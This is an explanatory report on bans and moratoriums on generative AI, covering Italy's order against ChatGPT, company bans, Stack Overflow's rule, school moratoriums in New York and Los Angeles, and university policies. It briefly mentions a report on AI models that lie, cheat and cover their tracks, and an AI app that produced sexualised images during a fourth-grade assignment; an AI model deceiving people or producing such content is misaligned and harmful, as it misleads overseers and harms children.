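# Why early bans on AI systems were lifted, and how long stricter ones would last

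## What counts as a ban on AI, and how long the best-known ones lasted

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Los Angeles schools banned it in December, and New York City schools did so in January. Banks and manufacturers blocked it on staff computers over the following months, and at the end of March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority issued an order that led OpenAI to block the service there. By that summer, Italy and New York had both allowed it again. People who doubt that much stricter measures could last, such as a halt to the development of the most powerful models, can cite those two cases, but how well the cases support that doubt depends on what counts as a ban and on when and how each one ended.

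### Terms

Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models behind ChatGPT in early 2023 would no longer qualify. The early bans dealt with generative AI as a product used by pupils, employees or website users, whereas the stricter proposals deal with frontier AI.

A precautionary restriction is a limit that someone imposes before harm is established, because they think the risk is serious or do not know how large it is. New York's school block fits this definition well, since it came five weeks after ChatGPT's release, when there was little to measure. Samsung's ban fits less well, because the company acted after its engineers had uploaded internal code and meeting recordings to ChatGPT, according to Fortune's 2023 survey of company policies, *Apple, Goldman Sachs,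 and Samsung among growing list of companies*. Calix, a Californian telecommunications company, falls somewhere between the two, because its chief executive cited Samsung's leak as the main reason for Calix's ban.

A moratorium is a ban meant to be temporary, with or without a stated end date. A pause is a halt to training or developing AI models by one or more developers. A deployment limit restricts who may use a finished model, or what they may use it for, but does not restrict its development.

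Nearly all the early bans limited the deployment of AI systems, and none paused their development. Italy's order came closest to a pause because it covered the personal data OpenAI used to train its models as well as the service itself. But the regulator asked for notices, opt-outs and a different legal basis for using the data, and did not ask OpenAI to stop building models.

### How a restriction ends

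A restriction with an end date expires on that date without any further decision. On 2 September 2026, Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices for all of its estimated 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The district can still renew it or end it early.

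A ban is lifted conditionally when the restricted party must first make specified changes. Italy's order against OpenAI is the clear example. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures and provided for the order to be suspended once OpenAI had carried out the first seven. OpenAI had asked for the order to be revoked, but the regulator only suspended it and kept the right to step in again if the company's changes fell short.

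A narrower ban can also replace a broad one, covering only some uses, users or products. Samsung seems to have made this kind of change in 2026. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) described permission for three named outside services, which staff would use alongside the company's own system.

In an outright reversal, whoever imposed the ban lifts it without asking for anything in return, as New York's schools chancellor did in May 2023.

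A ban's end is hardest to see when the people responsible for the rule stop enforcing it but leave it in place. Nobody announces the change, so there is no end date to put in a table.

An outright reversal suggests that the people in charge came to think the ban was a mistake, or at least not worth the trouble. But a ban that expired or was lifted on conditions may have done its job. One regulator, for example, got the seven changes it wanted after 29 days.

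### The durations

The table gives the four best-documented bans that have ended, and two restrictions that were still running in September 2026.

| Restriction | Start | End | Length | Manner of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 29 days | Conditional lifting |
| New York City schools' block | 3 January 2023 | 18 May 2023 | 135 days | Outright reversal |
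| JPMorgan's restriction on staff use | Late February 2023 | About August 2024 | About 18 months | Replacement: the bank supplied an assistant of its own |
| Samsung's ban on outside chatbots | Early May 2023 | 12 June 2026 | About 37 months | Replacement by permission for named services, in one division |
| Stack Overflow's rule against AI-written answers | December 2022 | None known | About 45 months by September 2026 | Apparently still in force, though the company tried to overturn it in 2023 |
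| Los Angeles schools' moratorium | 2 September 2026 | Due September 2027 | One year planned | Expiry, unless the district renews it or ends it early |

Of the four bans that have ended, the longest lasted about 40 times as long as the shortest. Italy and New York lifted theirs quickly, but Samsung's employees waited more than three years for theirs to end.

Some of these dates are more certain than others. Italy's count starts on the date of the order, which took effect when OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law in Europe. It ends on the day Chan (2023) reported the service's return in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*. New York's count ends when the chancellor publicly changed course, which may not be the day technicians unblocked the site.

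JPMorgan's figure is the least reliable because it runs until the bank was offering staff an approved assistant, which is different from unblocking ChatGPT. Samsung's end date covers only the division that makes phones and appliances. The chip-making division, where a leak might do the company the most harm, still had no end date when Nam wrote.

Los Angeles's first ban, from December 2022, is missing because it has no clear end. According to Mills Rodrigo, the superintendent was looking into a more permissive policy by August 2023 but had not necessarily adopted one.

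### Reversals make news

A table like this one overrepresents short bans because its cases come from the news. Journalists write about a school system or regulator dropping a ban, but not about a bank's block on a website entering its fourth year.

The lists from 2023 show how large the gap could be. Fortune named ten companies that had banned or restricted ChatGPT: Apple, Bank of America, Calix, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Northrop Grumman, Samsung and Verizon. Only two of them are in the table. The same is true of schools. Mills Rodrigo names five districts that banned the chatbot in the winter of 2022–23 and says the bans didn't last, but describes what happened next only in New York and Los Angeles, not in Seattle, Baltimore or Oakland.

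Bans that no one has written about could greatly change the typical length. The median length of the four bans that have ended is about 11 months. If for each of them there is one other ban, also from early 2023, that still stands and that no one has written about, the median of the eight is more than three years. That assumption may be wrong, but the four famous cases can't rule it out.

Some bans in online communities attract little notice. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) describes volunteer moderators who remove AI-written posts day after day, "largely unseen". Gilbert studies online communities and helps to moderate AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit that has struggled with such posts since late 2022. The forum's policy permits some uses of AI and lets people appeal, so it is a limit rather than a total ban. A search for lifted bans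 would never find this kind of restriction.

Counting written rules would create the opposite bias, overstating how many bans survive, because some have probably lapsed through lack of enforcement. A useful test case therefore needs both a written rule and some sign that people apply it.

### Stack Overflow's rule

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, meets both conditions better than most. In December 2022 it barred users from posting AI-written answers. According to the site's help page, as summarised in DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, users expect answers by humans, AI text can't reliably cite its sources, and anybody who wants a chatbot's answer can easily get one elsewhere.

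The ban was temporary at first, and it was popular. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) report in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* that it received 5,249 net upvotes, the highest score ever recorded on the network's discussion site.

The ban nearly ended within six months. In 2023 the company that runs the site moved to overturn it without consulting the elected volunteer moderators. A commenter in a Python programmers' forum thread, *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, described the change as an instruction to stop removing posts for being AI-written. That would have left the rule in place but unenforced. The moderators went on strike from June to August, and 125 of them signed a letter saying they would no longer close posts or handle users' complaints. Scholtz and colleagues found a visible dip in the number of questions closed during those months.

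Two years later the prohibition was on the site's help pages. *UQ* (2025), a test of language models on questions that no human had answered, checked each site's policy before posting any machine-written answers. It quoted Stack Overflow's rule that generative AI tools "may not be used to generate content for Stack Overflow". That quotation, from August 2025, is the best evidence on the rule's status.

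Later evidence points the same way but is less direct. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026), which presents a program for detecting ChatGPT's answers, treats the ban as current and reports that moderators used the program's recommendations to find and remove suspect posts. In September 2026, *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) cited the rule under the title "Policy: Generative AI (e.g., ChatGPT) is banned", which does not include the word "temporary". A citation shows only that the page existed when someone looked at it. Still, no source reports a repeal after 2023, and the rule is very probably still in force as it nears its fourth anniversary.

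The company has meanwhile allowed AI elsewhere. It tested AI-drafted answers on three smaller sister sites, where they stayed hidden until experienced users approved them. In June 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) announced a separate site where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, post solutions for one another under the name of a human owner. The separate site is consistent with the company wanting AI content without reopening the fight over the main site, though the announcement doesn't mention the ban.

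This one surviving ban shows that a restriction on generative AI introduced as "temporary" can survive an attempt by management to undo it and several generations of better models. But the rule places little burden on programmers, because it governs only what one website publishes and they can still ask a chatbot elsewhere.

Evidence from related sites suggests that such rules do only modest harm. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compares how activity changed in 18 communities on the wider Stack Exchange network that had announced bans by April 2023 and in similar communities that had no ban. Moderators enforced the bans with human review and detection software, and sometimes suspended accounts. After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, while the share that received an accepted answer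 within the usual time fell by 3.3%. The study found no significant effect in science and technology communities.

The rule also covers much less activity than it once did. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) counts 109,120 new questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026, a fall of 99%. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research that found questions declining after ChatGPT's release, as people took them to the chatbot instead. A ban can last a long time when most of the activity it covers has moved elsewhere, so its survival is weak evidence of how long a ban would last on something many people still badly want to do.

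### Six explanations for the reversals

There are six main possible reasons why some bans ended within weeks while others lasted for years. Several may apply to a single ban, but it matters which of them determined how long it lasted. A ban that ended because nobody could enforce it is poor evidence about one that inspectors could enforce.

1. Nobody could enforce the ban. A school district controls its own network and has little say over a pupil's phone, so circumvention (continued use by other routes, such as a personal phone or a VPN, which disguises where a user is connecting from) may have made the rule pointless.
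2. Doing without the tool cost too much. Samsung said that it opened up in 2026 to speed its adoption of AI and let staff pick the tools best suited to their work, and the price of abstaining presumably rises as the tools improve.
3. The risk went down. OpenAI changed its service to satisfy Italy, and companies could later buy enterprise versions, meaning chatbots sold with contractual limits on how the supplier keeps and uses an organisation's data.
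4. The ban was a stopgap from the start. JPMorgan's restriction was part of its standard controls on outside software, and Deutsche Bank said that it would use the time to work out how best to use ChatGPT.
5. No organised group defended it. Stack Overflow's ban had moderators who were willing to strike for it, and Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if New York or Los Angeles tries to roll back its 2026 restrictions.
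6. One official could undo it. A chancellor can drop a school block with an announcement, whereas the repeal of a statute takes a legislature. Italy fits this one badly, since the authority's president issued the order alone but its four-member board decided on the terms for suspending it.

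## School districts that banned ChatGPT, allowed it and restricted AI again

New York City's schools have had three policies on generative AI in less than four years. They blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, began encouraging teachers to use it that May, and in September 2026 barred children below high school from using generative AI in class. Los Angeles went through a similar cycle. Neither city kept the permissive policy that replaced its ban, so the reversals of 2023 are only limited evidence that bans on AI don't last.

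### The first bans

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT first, and New York, Seattle, Baltimore, Oakland and many smaller districts soon followed. The superintendent in Clifton, New Jersey, banned it on school devices because he thought it would be "the end of education as we know it" (Edutopia, *How Districts Are Navigating the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

New York blocked ChatGPT out of concern about cheating, according to Klein's *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (2023). But the block covered only the district's own devices and networks, so pupils could still use ChatGPT on a phone with mobile data or on a computer at home. This was a large gap in a rule against cheating, because pupils do their homework at home.

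The block was only partial inside schools too. The district had put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites that also included YouTube, Netflix and the games platform Roblox. Any school could request access for its staff and students. David Banks (2023), then schools chancellor, described the arrangement in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, an article for the education news site Chalkbeat. He wrote that it had let principals and teachers use ChatGPT "while also signaling fear and risk", and that it had led to more than 1,000 news articles. He did not say how many schools had asked for access.

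### Why New York lifted its block

Banks published that article on 18 May 2023 to announce that the district would now encourage the use of AI. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led the district to overlook how the technology could help students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it in their working lives. He said some of the city's teachers were already using it well, and described a Queens middle school where pupils debated AI prejudice and checked the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, while their teachers tried using it to plan lessons and grade papers. He also wanted to spread the benefits fairly, so that AI would not widen the gap between rich and poor.

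Of the six explanations for why bans end, these reasons best support the second, that going without the tool meant giving up too much. By Banks's account, the district changed its estimate of the technology's value after officials talked to teachers and technology companies. He did not mention GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI had given paying subscribers in March.

Banks offered no evidence that the risk had gone down, such as pupils cheating less or teachers getting better at catching them. He called the original caution justified, which fits the idea that the ban was a stopgap, but he wrote that with hindsight.

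The chancellor didn't mention circumvention either, but this is weak evidence that it played no part, since an official who has just dropped a rule has little reason to add that it never worked. His article was enough to change the direction of the country's largest school district, which shows how easily one official could undo the block, and nobody seems to have organised to defend it.

It isn't certain that the education department lifted the block. Klein asked whether it would keep restricting ChatGPT in some form, and the department had not answered when the story appeared five days after Banks's article. Officials had clearly stopped discouraging use of the chatbot, but they may have left it on the restricted list for some time.

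New York's ban was a light burden, so its reversal is poor evidence about bans that seriously limit what people can do. The reversal also shows that light bans don't always last. Stack Overflow's rule is light too, but the site's moderators went on strike to defend it.

### Districts that kept their bans

Many districts did not follow New York. The research arm of Education Week, a newspaper for school staff, surveyed 924 teachers and school and district leaders between 30 November and 6 December 2023. Of these, 73% said their district did not ban ChatGPT and similar tools, 20% said teachers could use them but students could not, and 7% said neither could (Klein, 2024, *Does Your District Ban ChatGPT?*).

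A year after ChatGPT's release, and six months after New York's reversal, 27% of these educators worked in districts that barred students from using it. The survey counted educators, so the percentage of districts with a ban may have been different. One survey also can't show whether the share was falling, although the experts Klein consulted thought the districts with bans were going against the trend.

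Some of these bans lasted much longer. In August 2025, at the start of the fourth school year with ChatGPT, many districts still did not allow it on school devices, according to Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025). Many educators told Axios that they had no way to stop children from using it on personal devices. A district can keep an imperfect filter running at very little cost, and these bans had continued for years while pupils got round them. This suggests that a school ban can last even when pupils can circumvent it.

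OpenAI's terms may also have helped, since they barred children under 13 from using ChatGPT and required a parent's permission for those aged 13 to 18. A district that blocked it for young children was only enforcing the company's rule.

Los Angeles moved towards controlled use. In March 2024 its superintendent launched Ed, the district's own chatbot, which CalMatters' *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* later cited as an example of poor vetting. By the summer of 2026, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools if they had taken a digital citizenship course and reviewed the district's rules on responsible use, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive, a news site for school administrators.

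### New York's draft guidance and the campaign against it

In March 2026 Kamar Samuels, schools chancellor under New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced AI guidance based on traffic-light colours. Staff could not use AI to decide grades, discipline or special education plans, but could use it to plan lessons and draft messages, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). Almost all student use got a yellow light, which left the decision to individual teachers.

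Opponents had organised before the draft appeared. The AI Moratorium Coalition, which teachers, students and parents had launched the previous autumn, wanted a complete two-year moratorium on AI in classrooms. Thousands of parents signed a petition for a moratorium, and a majority of the City Council endorsed a pause, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC. In June Samuels delayed the guidance and conceded that it had "missed the mark", according to Mills Rodrigo. He also told principals to stop buying software until the city had new rules.

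Hidalgo concludes that "parents forced this". The timing supports that conclusion, because the same mayor and chancellor were in office in March and September, so a change of leadership can't explain why a permissive draft became a moratorium. But the campaign was also part of a wider backlash against technology in schools, and Mamdani had won office partly on promises to protect consumers. A mayor with closer ties to the technology industry might not have acted on the same petition.

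The campaign in Los Angeles was initially about screens in general. Parents there formed a group in 2025, according to The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026). Some had chosen not to give their children screens at home, then found that the school had handed out devices in kindergarten. Others reported that an AI app had produced sexualised images when fourth graders were assigned to use it to make portraits of the storybook character Pippi Longstocking. Earlier in 2026 the district had set screen time limits for each grade, ended device use in kindergarten and first grade, and stopped students from browsing YouTube on their own.

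### The restrictions of September 2026

New York City announced its policy on 2 September, eight days before classes began. During the 2026–27 school year, students from the city's programme for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14, may not use any software with generative AI features aimed at students. The rule covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the district's enrolment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

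High school students have slightly more access. At most 50,000 of them, roughly one in six, may take part in pilots of five approved products. Each school may run the pilots in at most five classes, and each product has its own limits. Students may use Quill, a reading and writing program, for 15 minutes a week, and the maths tutor Edia for 20 minutes a week and never for homework, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. All high school students must also complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks. Hidalgo adds that the city blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots in every grade. The city also bans "companion" chatbots, which offer emotional support, for all students.

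The exemptions cover assistive technology for students with disabilities, necessary tools for students learning English, and career courses that require AI. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade. AI grading was one of the experiments in Queens that Banks had described as promising in 2023.

To enforce this, the city is switching off the AI features in about 38 products already used in schools, and it will drop any product whose AI it can't disconnect. The affected products include Amira Learning, a reading tutor, and programs from the educational publisher HMH (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Officials did not publish the full list. They also left unclear how they would enforce the policy and how much AI they would accept in a product (Chalkbeat, 2026, *NYC's new school AI ban explained*).

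Los Angeles announced its moratorium later the same day, at the first meeting of a school board committee on generative AI. Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that software now blocked every generative AI tool on student laptops and tablets. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, said, "Currently, there is no access to generative AI for any student." Surprised parents who had come to ask for a moratorium rewrote their speeches on the spot to thank the district. The news also surprised school board members, which suggests that district staff made the decision without a board vote.

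The Los Angeles filter seems to extend beyond school networks. A student who signs in to a district profile on a personal laptop gets the same blocked page as on a school computer, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (2026). Students can presumably avoid the block by signing out or using a phone.

### How the two rounds differ

| | New York, January 2023 | New York, September 2026 | Los Angeles, September 2026 |
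|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Cheating and other misuse | Learning, safety and contact with teachers | Time to review classroom use and safeguards |
| People covered | Students and staff, unless their school requested access | Students through eighth grade, with tight limits in high school | All students |
| Technology covered | ChatGPT | Generative AI in any software for students | All generative AI tools |
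| Enforcement | Filter on district devices and networks | Filters, disabled features and cancelled products | Filter on district devices and student profiles |
| Organised support | None known | Parents' groups, some teachers, most of the City Council | Parents' groups |
| End date | None known | End of the 2026–27 school year | End of the 2026–27 school year |

The change in the stated reason for restrictions may matter most for how long the new ones last. A rule against cheating loses much of its purpose once teachers change how they set and mark work. In 2026 Mamdani argued that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Better chatbots don't weaken that argument and may strengthen it, because they leave children with less to do.

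AI systems became much better between the two rounds, yet both districts ended up with stricter rules. This is a problem for any simple claim that bans give way because better tools make going without them a greater disadvantage. The claim may still hold for employees, whose output suffers if a competitor's staff have better software. But a nine-year-old has no such competitor, and the adults who set the policy don't lose out when the child goes without AI.

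Some of the new support comes from worries about AI that have little to do with classrooms. Jo Anne Simon, a state legislator, backed New York's moratorium by citing a recent report on AI models that lie, cheat and cover their tracks. She was the exception among the politicians the mayor's office quoted, most of whom talked about children's development or the power of technology companies.

Some supporters of the new restrictions also want them to go further. Kelly Clancy, who leads the group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, complained that New York's screen-time limits were only recommendations and that the high school pilots would make students "guinea pigs for big tech". Teachers in the AI Moratorium Coalition want tighter rules for high schools. An official who repeated Banks's announcement would face opposition from these groups, while Banks faced no comparable group.

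A panel of students, parents, teachers, politicians and outside experts will recommend what New York should do next, in a report due in April 2027. The panel includes the head of Tech:NYC, a technology industry group, who has already asked for more AI in high schools, and Robert Carroll, a state legislator who introduced a bill similar to the city's policy. If the state passed such a law, a chancellor could no longer drop the restriction alone.

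Both moratoriums expire with the school year unless officials renew them, so they could lapse even if most parents and officials still support them. Such a lapse would not be a reversal like those in 2023.

The evidence for that decision will probably be thin. New York wants to assess the effect of its moratorium, but officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI its schools were already using, so they will struggle to compare the moratorium year with earlier years. Wider research is mixed, with some studies finding that personalised AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking (Axios, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026).

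### AI in other software and at home

Critics of the new restrictions say that schools can no longer separate AI from the rest of their software. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, says that switching it off across a whole district is very difficult and perhaps impossible. The school board of Fairfax County, Virginia, faced this problem when it debated its own restrictions in July 2026. Google now puts an AI summary above its search links, and the design program Canva and many Adobe products include generative AI whether or not a student wants it. Some board members feared that an outright ban would be too broad without a clear definition of the technology, according to the local news site FFXnow (2026).

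Supporters reply that this is a reason for schools to take control. One speaker in the Fairfax debate said students should not be "an ungoverned test case" while adults work out what the children already have in their hands. New York has some power to act on that view because it is a very large customer. In 2023 it could only block OpenAI's website, but in 2026 it could tell companies that sell to its schools to disable a feature or lose the business. Mamdani said the city would work with companies whose products fell short of its standards, so some of these products may return through something like conditional lifting.

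School districts cannot control AI use at home. In *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, Ross (2026) points out that students can still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on their own devices and accounts, and argues that teaching them when to use AI may therefore matter more than restricting it. Los Angeles and New York State have both introduced school phone bans since 2023, which make it harder for students to use their own devices during the school day.

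Home use of AI defeats a school ban meant to stop pupils from cheating on homework, but it does much less to undermine one meant to keep AI out of lessons or stop teachers from assigning it. The fourth graders in Los Angeles used the image generator because their school told them to, and a school can end that without controlling pupils' phones. For families who keep screens out of the home, school was where their children got access.

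The restrictions also face an objection about fairness, because access to AI at home varies between families. Jean-Claude Brizard, the head of the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called New York's policy a "knee-jerk reaction", much as Banks had described the first one. Brizard expects richer parents to teach their children to use AI while poorer children in the city lose out. New York's answer is its lessons and pilots, but these start in ninth grade, and the pilots include only about one in six high school students. The objection looks stronger for teenagers who will soon be looking for work than for young children. New York's rules roughly follow that distinction by age, while Los Angeles's cover every grade.

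### Other districts and state laws

Besides New York and Los Angeles, individual districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have put bans in place, and Chicago could follow, according to Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026). Most districts still have not forbidden student use. Five weeks after the Los Angeles announcement, EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found education experts and students there divided over it.

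State legislatures have mostly told districts to write a policy without saying how strict it should be. Ohio gave its districts until 1 July 2026 to adopt one, and an Idaho law signed in March requires local policies along with standards for teaching AI literacy, according to News From The States, a network of state newsrooms. A Maryland measure gives each school system 120 days after the state publishes guidance, according to the Maryland General Assembly's text of the measure. Utah went further and banned schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about students' learning. Utah's ban is narrower than New York's moratorium but should be harder to undo because it is a statute.

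In October 2026 the school board of Frederick County, Maryland, voted 6–1 to restrict AI from pre-kindergarten to twelfth grade, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026). Earlier that year a district official had said the county was considering Google's Gemini for its schools, and the county introduced it only weeks before the vote.

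## Universities' move from prohibition to rules on use

Universities began restricting ChatGPT in the same winter as the school districts. They couldn't filter students' own laptops, so they mostly made rules about the work students handed in. Many of these first rules let teachers make exceptions, and the more permissive rules that followed usually let teachers prohibit AI in their courses. When a university lifted its ban, it had therefore often changed only the default, and many teachers still prohibited AI.

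### Hong Kong

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) reversed its ban on ChatGPT within six months. Ian Holliday, its vice-president for teaching and learning, emailed the campus on 17 February 2023, according to Shroffed's *The role of ChatGPT in Hong Kong's higher education system* (2023). He banned ChatGPT and all similar tools from classes, coursework and assessment unless the course instructor gave written permission. Teachers who suspected a student of using one could call the student in to discuss the work, or set an extra oral or written exam.

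In *About ChatGPT*, Holliday called the ban an interim measure. He wrote that the university needed a campus debate before it could settle on a long-term policy, but that it was in the middle of a semester "with little room for manoeuvre".

HKU gave its staff access to ChatGPT first, while students waited for a policy. The university's Senate endorsed one in June, and on 3 August HKU announced the end of the student ban, 167 days after Holliday's email. Students could now use AI for assignments "unless specifically banned", as Chen reported in *University of Hong Kong allows artificial intelligence program ChatGPT for students*. From September the university supplied the tools free, limiting each student to 20 prompts a month.

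In The Standard's *HKU makes U turn to allow ChatGPT use*, Holliday gave two reasons for the original ban. In February HKU could not guarantee all students equal access to AI, and it did not know how to keep exams secure and fair. Free access largely solved the first problem. To address the second, HKU (2023) encouraged teachers to use oral exams, exams without devices and live presentations. A year later, in *GenAI*, Holliday (2024) asked teachers who had not yet revised their assessments to look at them "as a matter of urgency".

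HKU's ban is a better example of a stopgap than New York's school block, because Holliday called his ban temporary when he imposed it. He also had specific problems to solve before lifting it, and the university at least partly solved them.

Journalists disagreed on what counted as a ban. In March 2023 the Chinese University of Hong Kong required students to get their tutors' permission before using AI. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong education university approves use of ChatGPT in coursework* (2023) listed this as a ban, while the South China Morning Post named the university as one of two that had "embraced" ChatGPT.

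### Sciences Po and the Russell Group

On 27 January 2023, Sciences Po, a social science university in Paris, announced a ban on ChatGPT and all other AI-based tools. It threatened offenders with expulsion, or even exclusion from French higher education as a whole. A Reuters report carried by Euronews (2023) said the ban was meant to prevent fraud and plagiarism.

But the rule forbade students to use AI for written work or presentations "without transparent referencing", and it made an exception for supervised use in a course. Read literally, it allowed students to use ChatGPT if they cited it. Université Paris 1's *University Codes of Conduct in the Use of ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces the press release, followed by a true-or-false quiz. The correct answer to the statement that Sciences Po forbids students to use ChatGPT under all circumstances is "false". Sciences Po therefore had much less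 to reverse than the headlines implied, and its rule shouldn't be counted as a failed ban.

Other French universities have stricter rules today. Aix-Marseille Université's *Charte sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle au sein de l'UFR Sciences* (2026) classes the use of AI in assessed work as fraud unless the university has expressly authorised it. This is close to the rule HKU dropped in 2023.

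In Britain, several universities banned ChatGPT in March 2023, including some members of the Russell Group, an association of 24 research universities, according to Quartz. On 3 July the group published five joint principles in Russell Group's *Principles on the use of generative AI tools in education* (2023). Its members promised to:

- help students and staff become AI-literate
- equip staff to guide students in using AI
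- adapt teaching and assessment, and support equal access
- uphold academic rigour and integrity
- share good practice as the technology changes

The principles encouraged departments to apply university policy in their own context, but did not give students a general right to use AI. All 24 members had already revised their conduct rules to make clear where AI use was inappropriate, according to Scientific Computing World.

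The London School of Economics (LSE), a member of the group, kept its general prohibition for another year. Its 2023 rule barred AI from assessment unless a department decided otherwise (LSE DSI, *Our Generative AI policy*). In May 2024 the school's education committee agreed to lift the prohibition from the next academic year (LSE, *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in education*, 2024). Every department then had to choose between no authorised use of AI in assessment, limited use and full use, either for the whole department or for each course, so departments can still prohibit it.

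### Counts of university policies

In May 2023, Xiao, Chen and Bao published the first large count of university ChatGPT policies, *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing*. They recorded whether each of the top 500 universities in a world ranking had a policy, what it contained and when the university issued it. They found no policy at 368 universities (74%), and classed 89 as embracing ChatGPT and 43 as banning it. Most of the universities with bans let individual instructors make exceptions.

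Most universities never banned AI. Even at the height of the early restrictions, only about 9% of these universities had a ban, and few of those bans were absolute.

Later counts can't show whether that share rose or fell, because they used different samples and definitions. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tagged the themes in 91 university policies from a collection kept by a university teaching centre. *Silent on Code?* (2026) compared guidance at Canadian polytechnics and research universities. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) classified 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British.

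| Count | What it treated as prohibition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing*, May 2023 | A university ban, usually with exceptions by instructors | 43 of 132 universities with a policy (33%) |
| *Beyond Detection*, July 2026 | The theme of "total prohibition" anywhere in a policy | 14 of 91 policies (15%) |
| *Silent on Code?*, November 2026 | No use unless the instructor permits it | 12 of 27 institutions (44%) |
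| Ansari, November 2026 | Prohibition as the default | 4 of 55 documents (7%) |

The two counts from November 2026 differ by a factor of six. Part of the gap may be real, since they cover different countries and the Canadian polytechnics were stricter than the universities (8 of 13 against 4 of 14). Differences in definition probably explain some of it too. The Canadian count includes Toronto, McMaster, British Columbia and Manitoba, where students may not use AI unless their instructor permits it. Another researcher could describe the same rule as leaving the decision to staff, as Ansari did for 14 documents.

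Ansari's 7% has other weaknesses as a measure of how many universities ban AI. About ten of the documents are rules for authors from publishers and editors, and nine come from a single university, King's College London. A language model made the initial classifications, and only Ansari checked them. The result is still a useful sign of the form policies usually take, since 24 of the documents permit AI within limits and 31 define categories of use.

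All of these counts describe written policy, which often doesn't determine what happens in a course. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 343 universities in five countries that found discretion for instructors was widespread. The paper points out that a university can promote AI literacy and still prohibit AI in a particular assessment.

There is little evidence on the rules in individual courses. In a survey of data science teachers, 16.7% prohibited AI entirely and the rest allowed it for tasks they chose, according to *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026). The percentages suggest that only about a dozen people answered. Data science teachers may also be more favorable to AI than teachers of essay writing, so bans could be much more common in other subjects.

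### Why universities struggled to enforce bans

To punish a student for using AI, a university first has to show that the student used it. Some hoped that detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, would provide the evidence. But as early as March 2023 an official at the Education University of Hong Kong conceded that these tools were "not that effective at this point", according to RTHK's *Go ahead and embrace AI chatbots, EdU tells students* (2023).

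Controlled tests supported that view. Ansari cites research that found detectors inaccurate and unreliable, and other studies that found they misclassified the writing of non-native English speakers at high rates. Those misclassifications make detectors unfair at a university with many foreign students.

Even a low error rate would cause trouble at a university's scale. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays, a university that collected 50,000 honest essays a year would get 500 false alarms, and the accused students would have no simple way to prove they wrote their own work.

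Universities have not regained confidence in detectors since. Of the 23 documents in Ansari's sample that take a position on detection, 16 reject it, five accept a detector's result only as an indication and one requires detection. LSE still cited the difficulty of detecting AI when it set its 2025–26 policy.

Without a reliable detector, enforcement depends on the teacher's suspicion. The University of Liège in Belgium tells students that experience gives teachers "the intuition to detect fraud", which a detector may back up. The university says the teacher can then set an oral exam or ask the student how they wrote the assignment. An oral exam is better evidence than a detector's score, but a teacher with 200 students can't hold one for every essay.

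*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) surveyed students at a selective American college and found that more than 80% were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The students said they would use it less under stricter policies, so a rule may have some effect even if the college can't enforce it. But many didn't know the rules, and their stated intentions are weak evidence of how they would act.

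Leaving the decision to teachers added to the confusion, because a student could face different rules in every course. Programming instructors complained about this in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025). *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the practice also burdens teachers and makes enforcement unpredictable.

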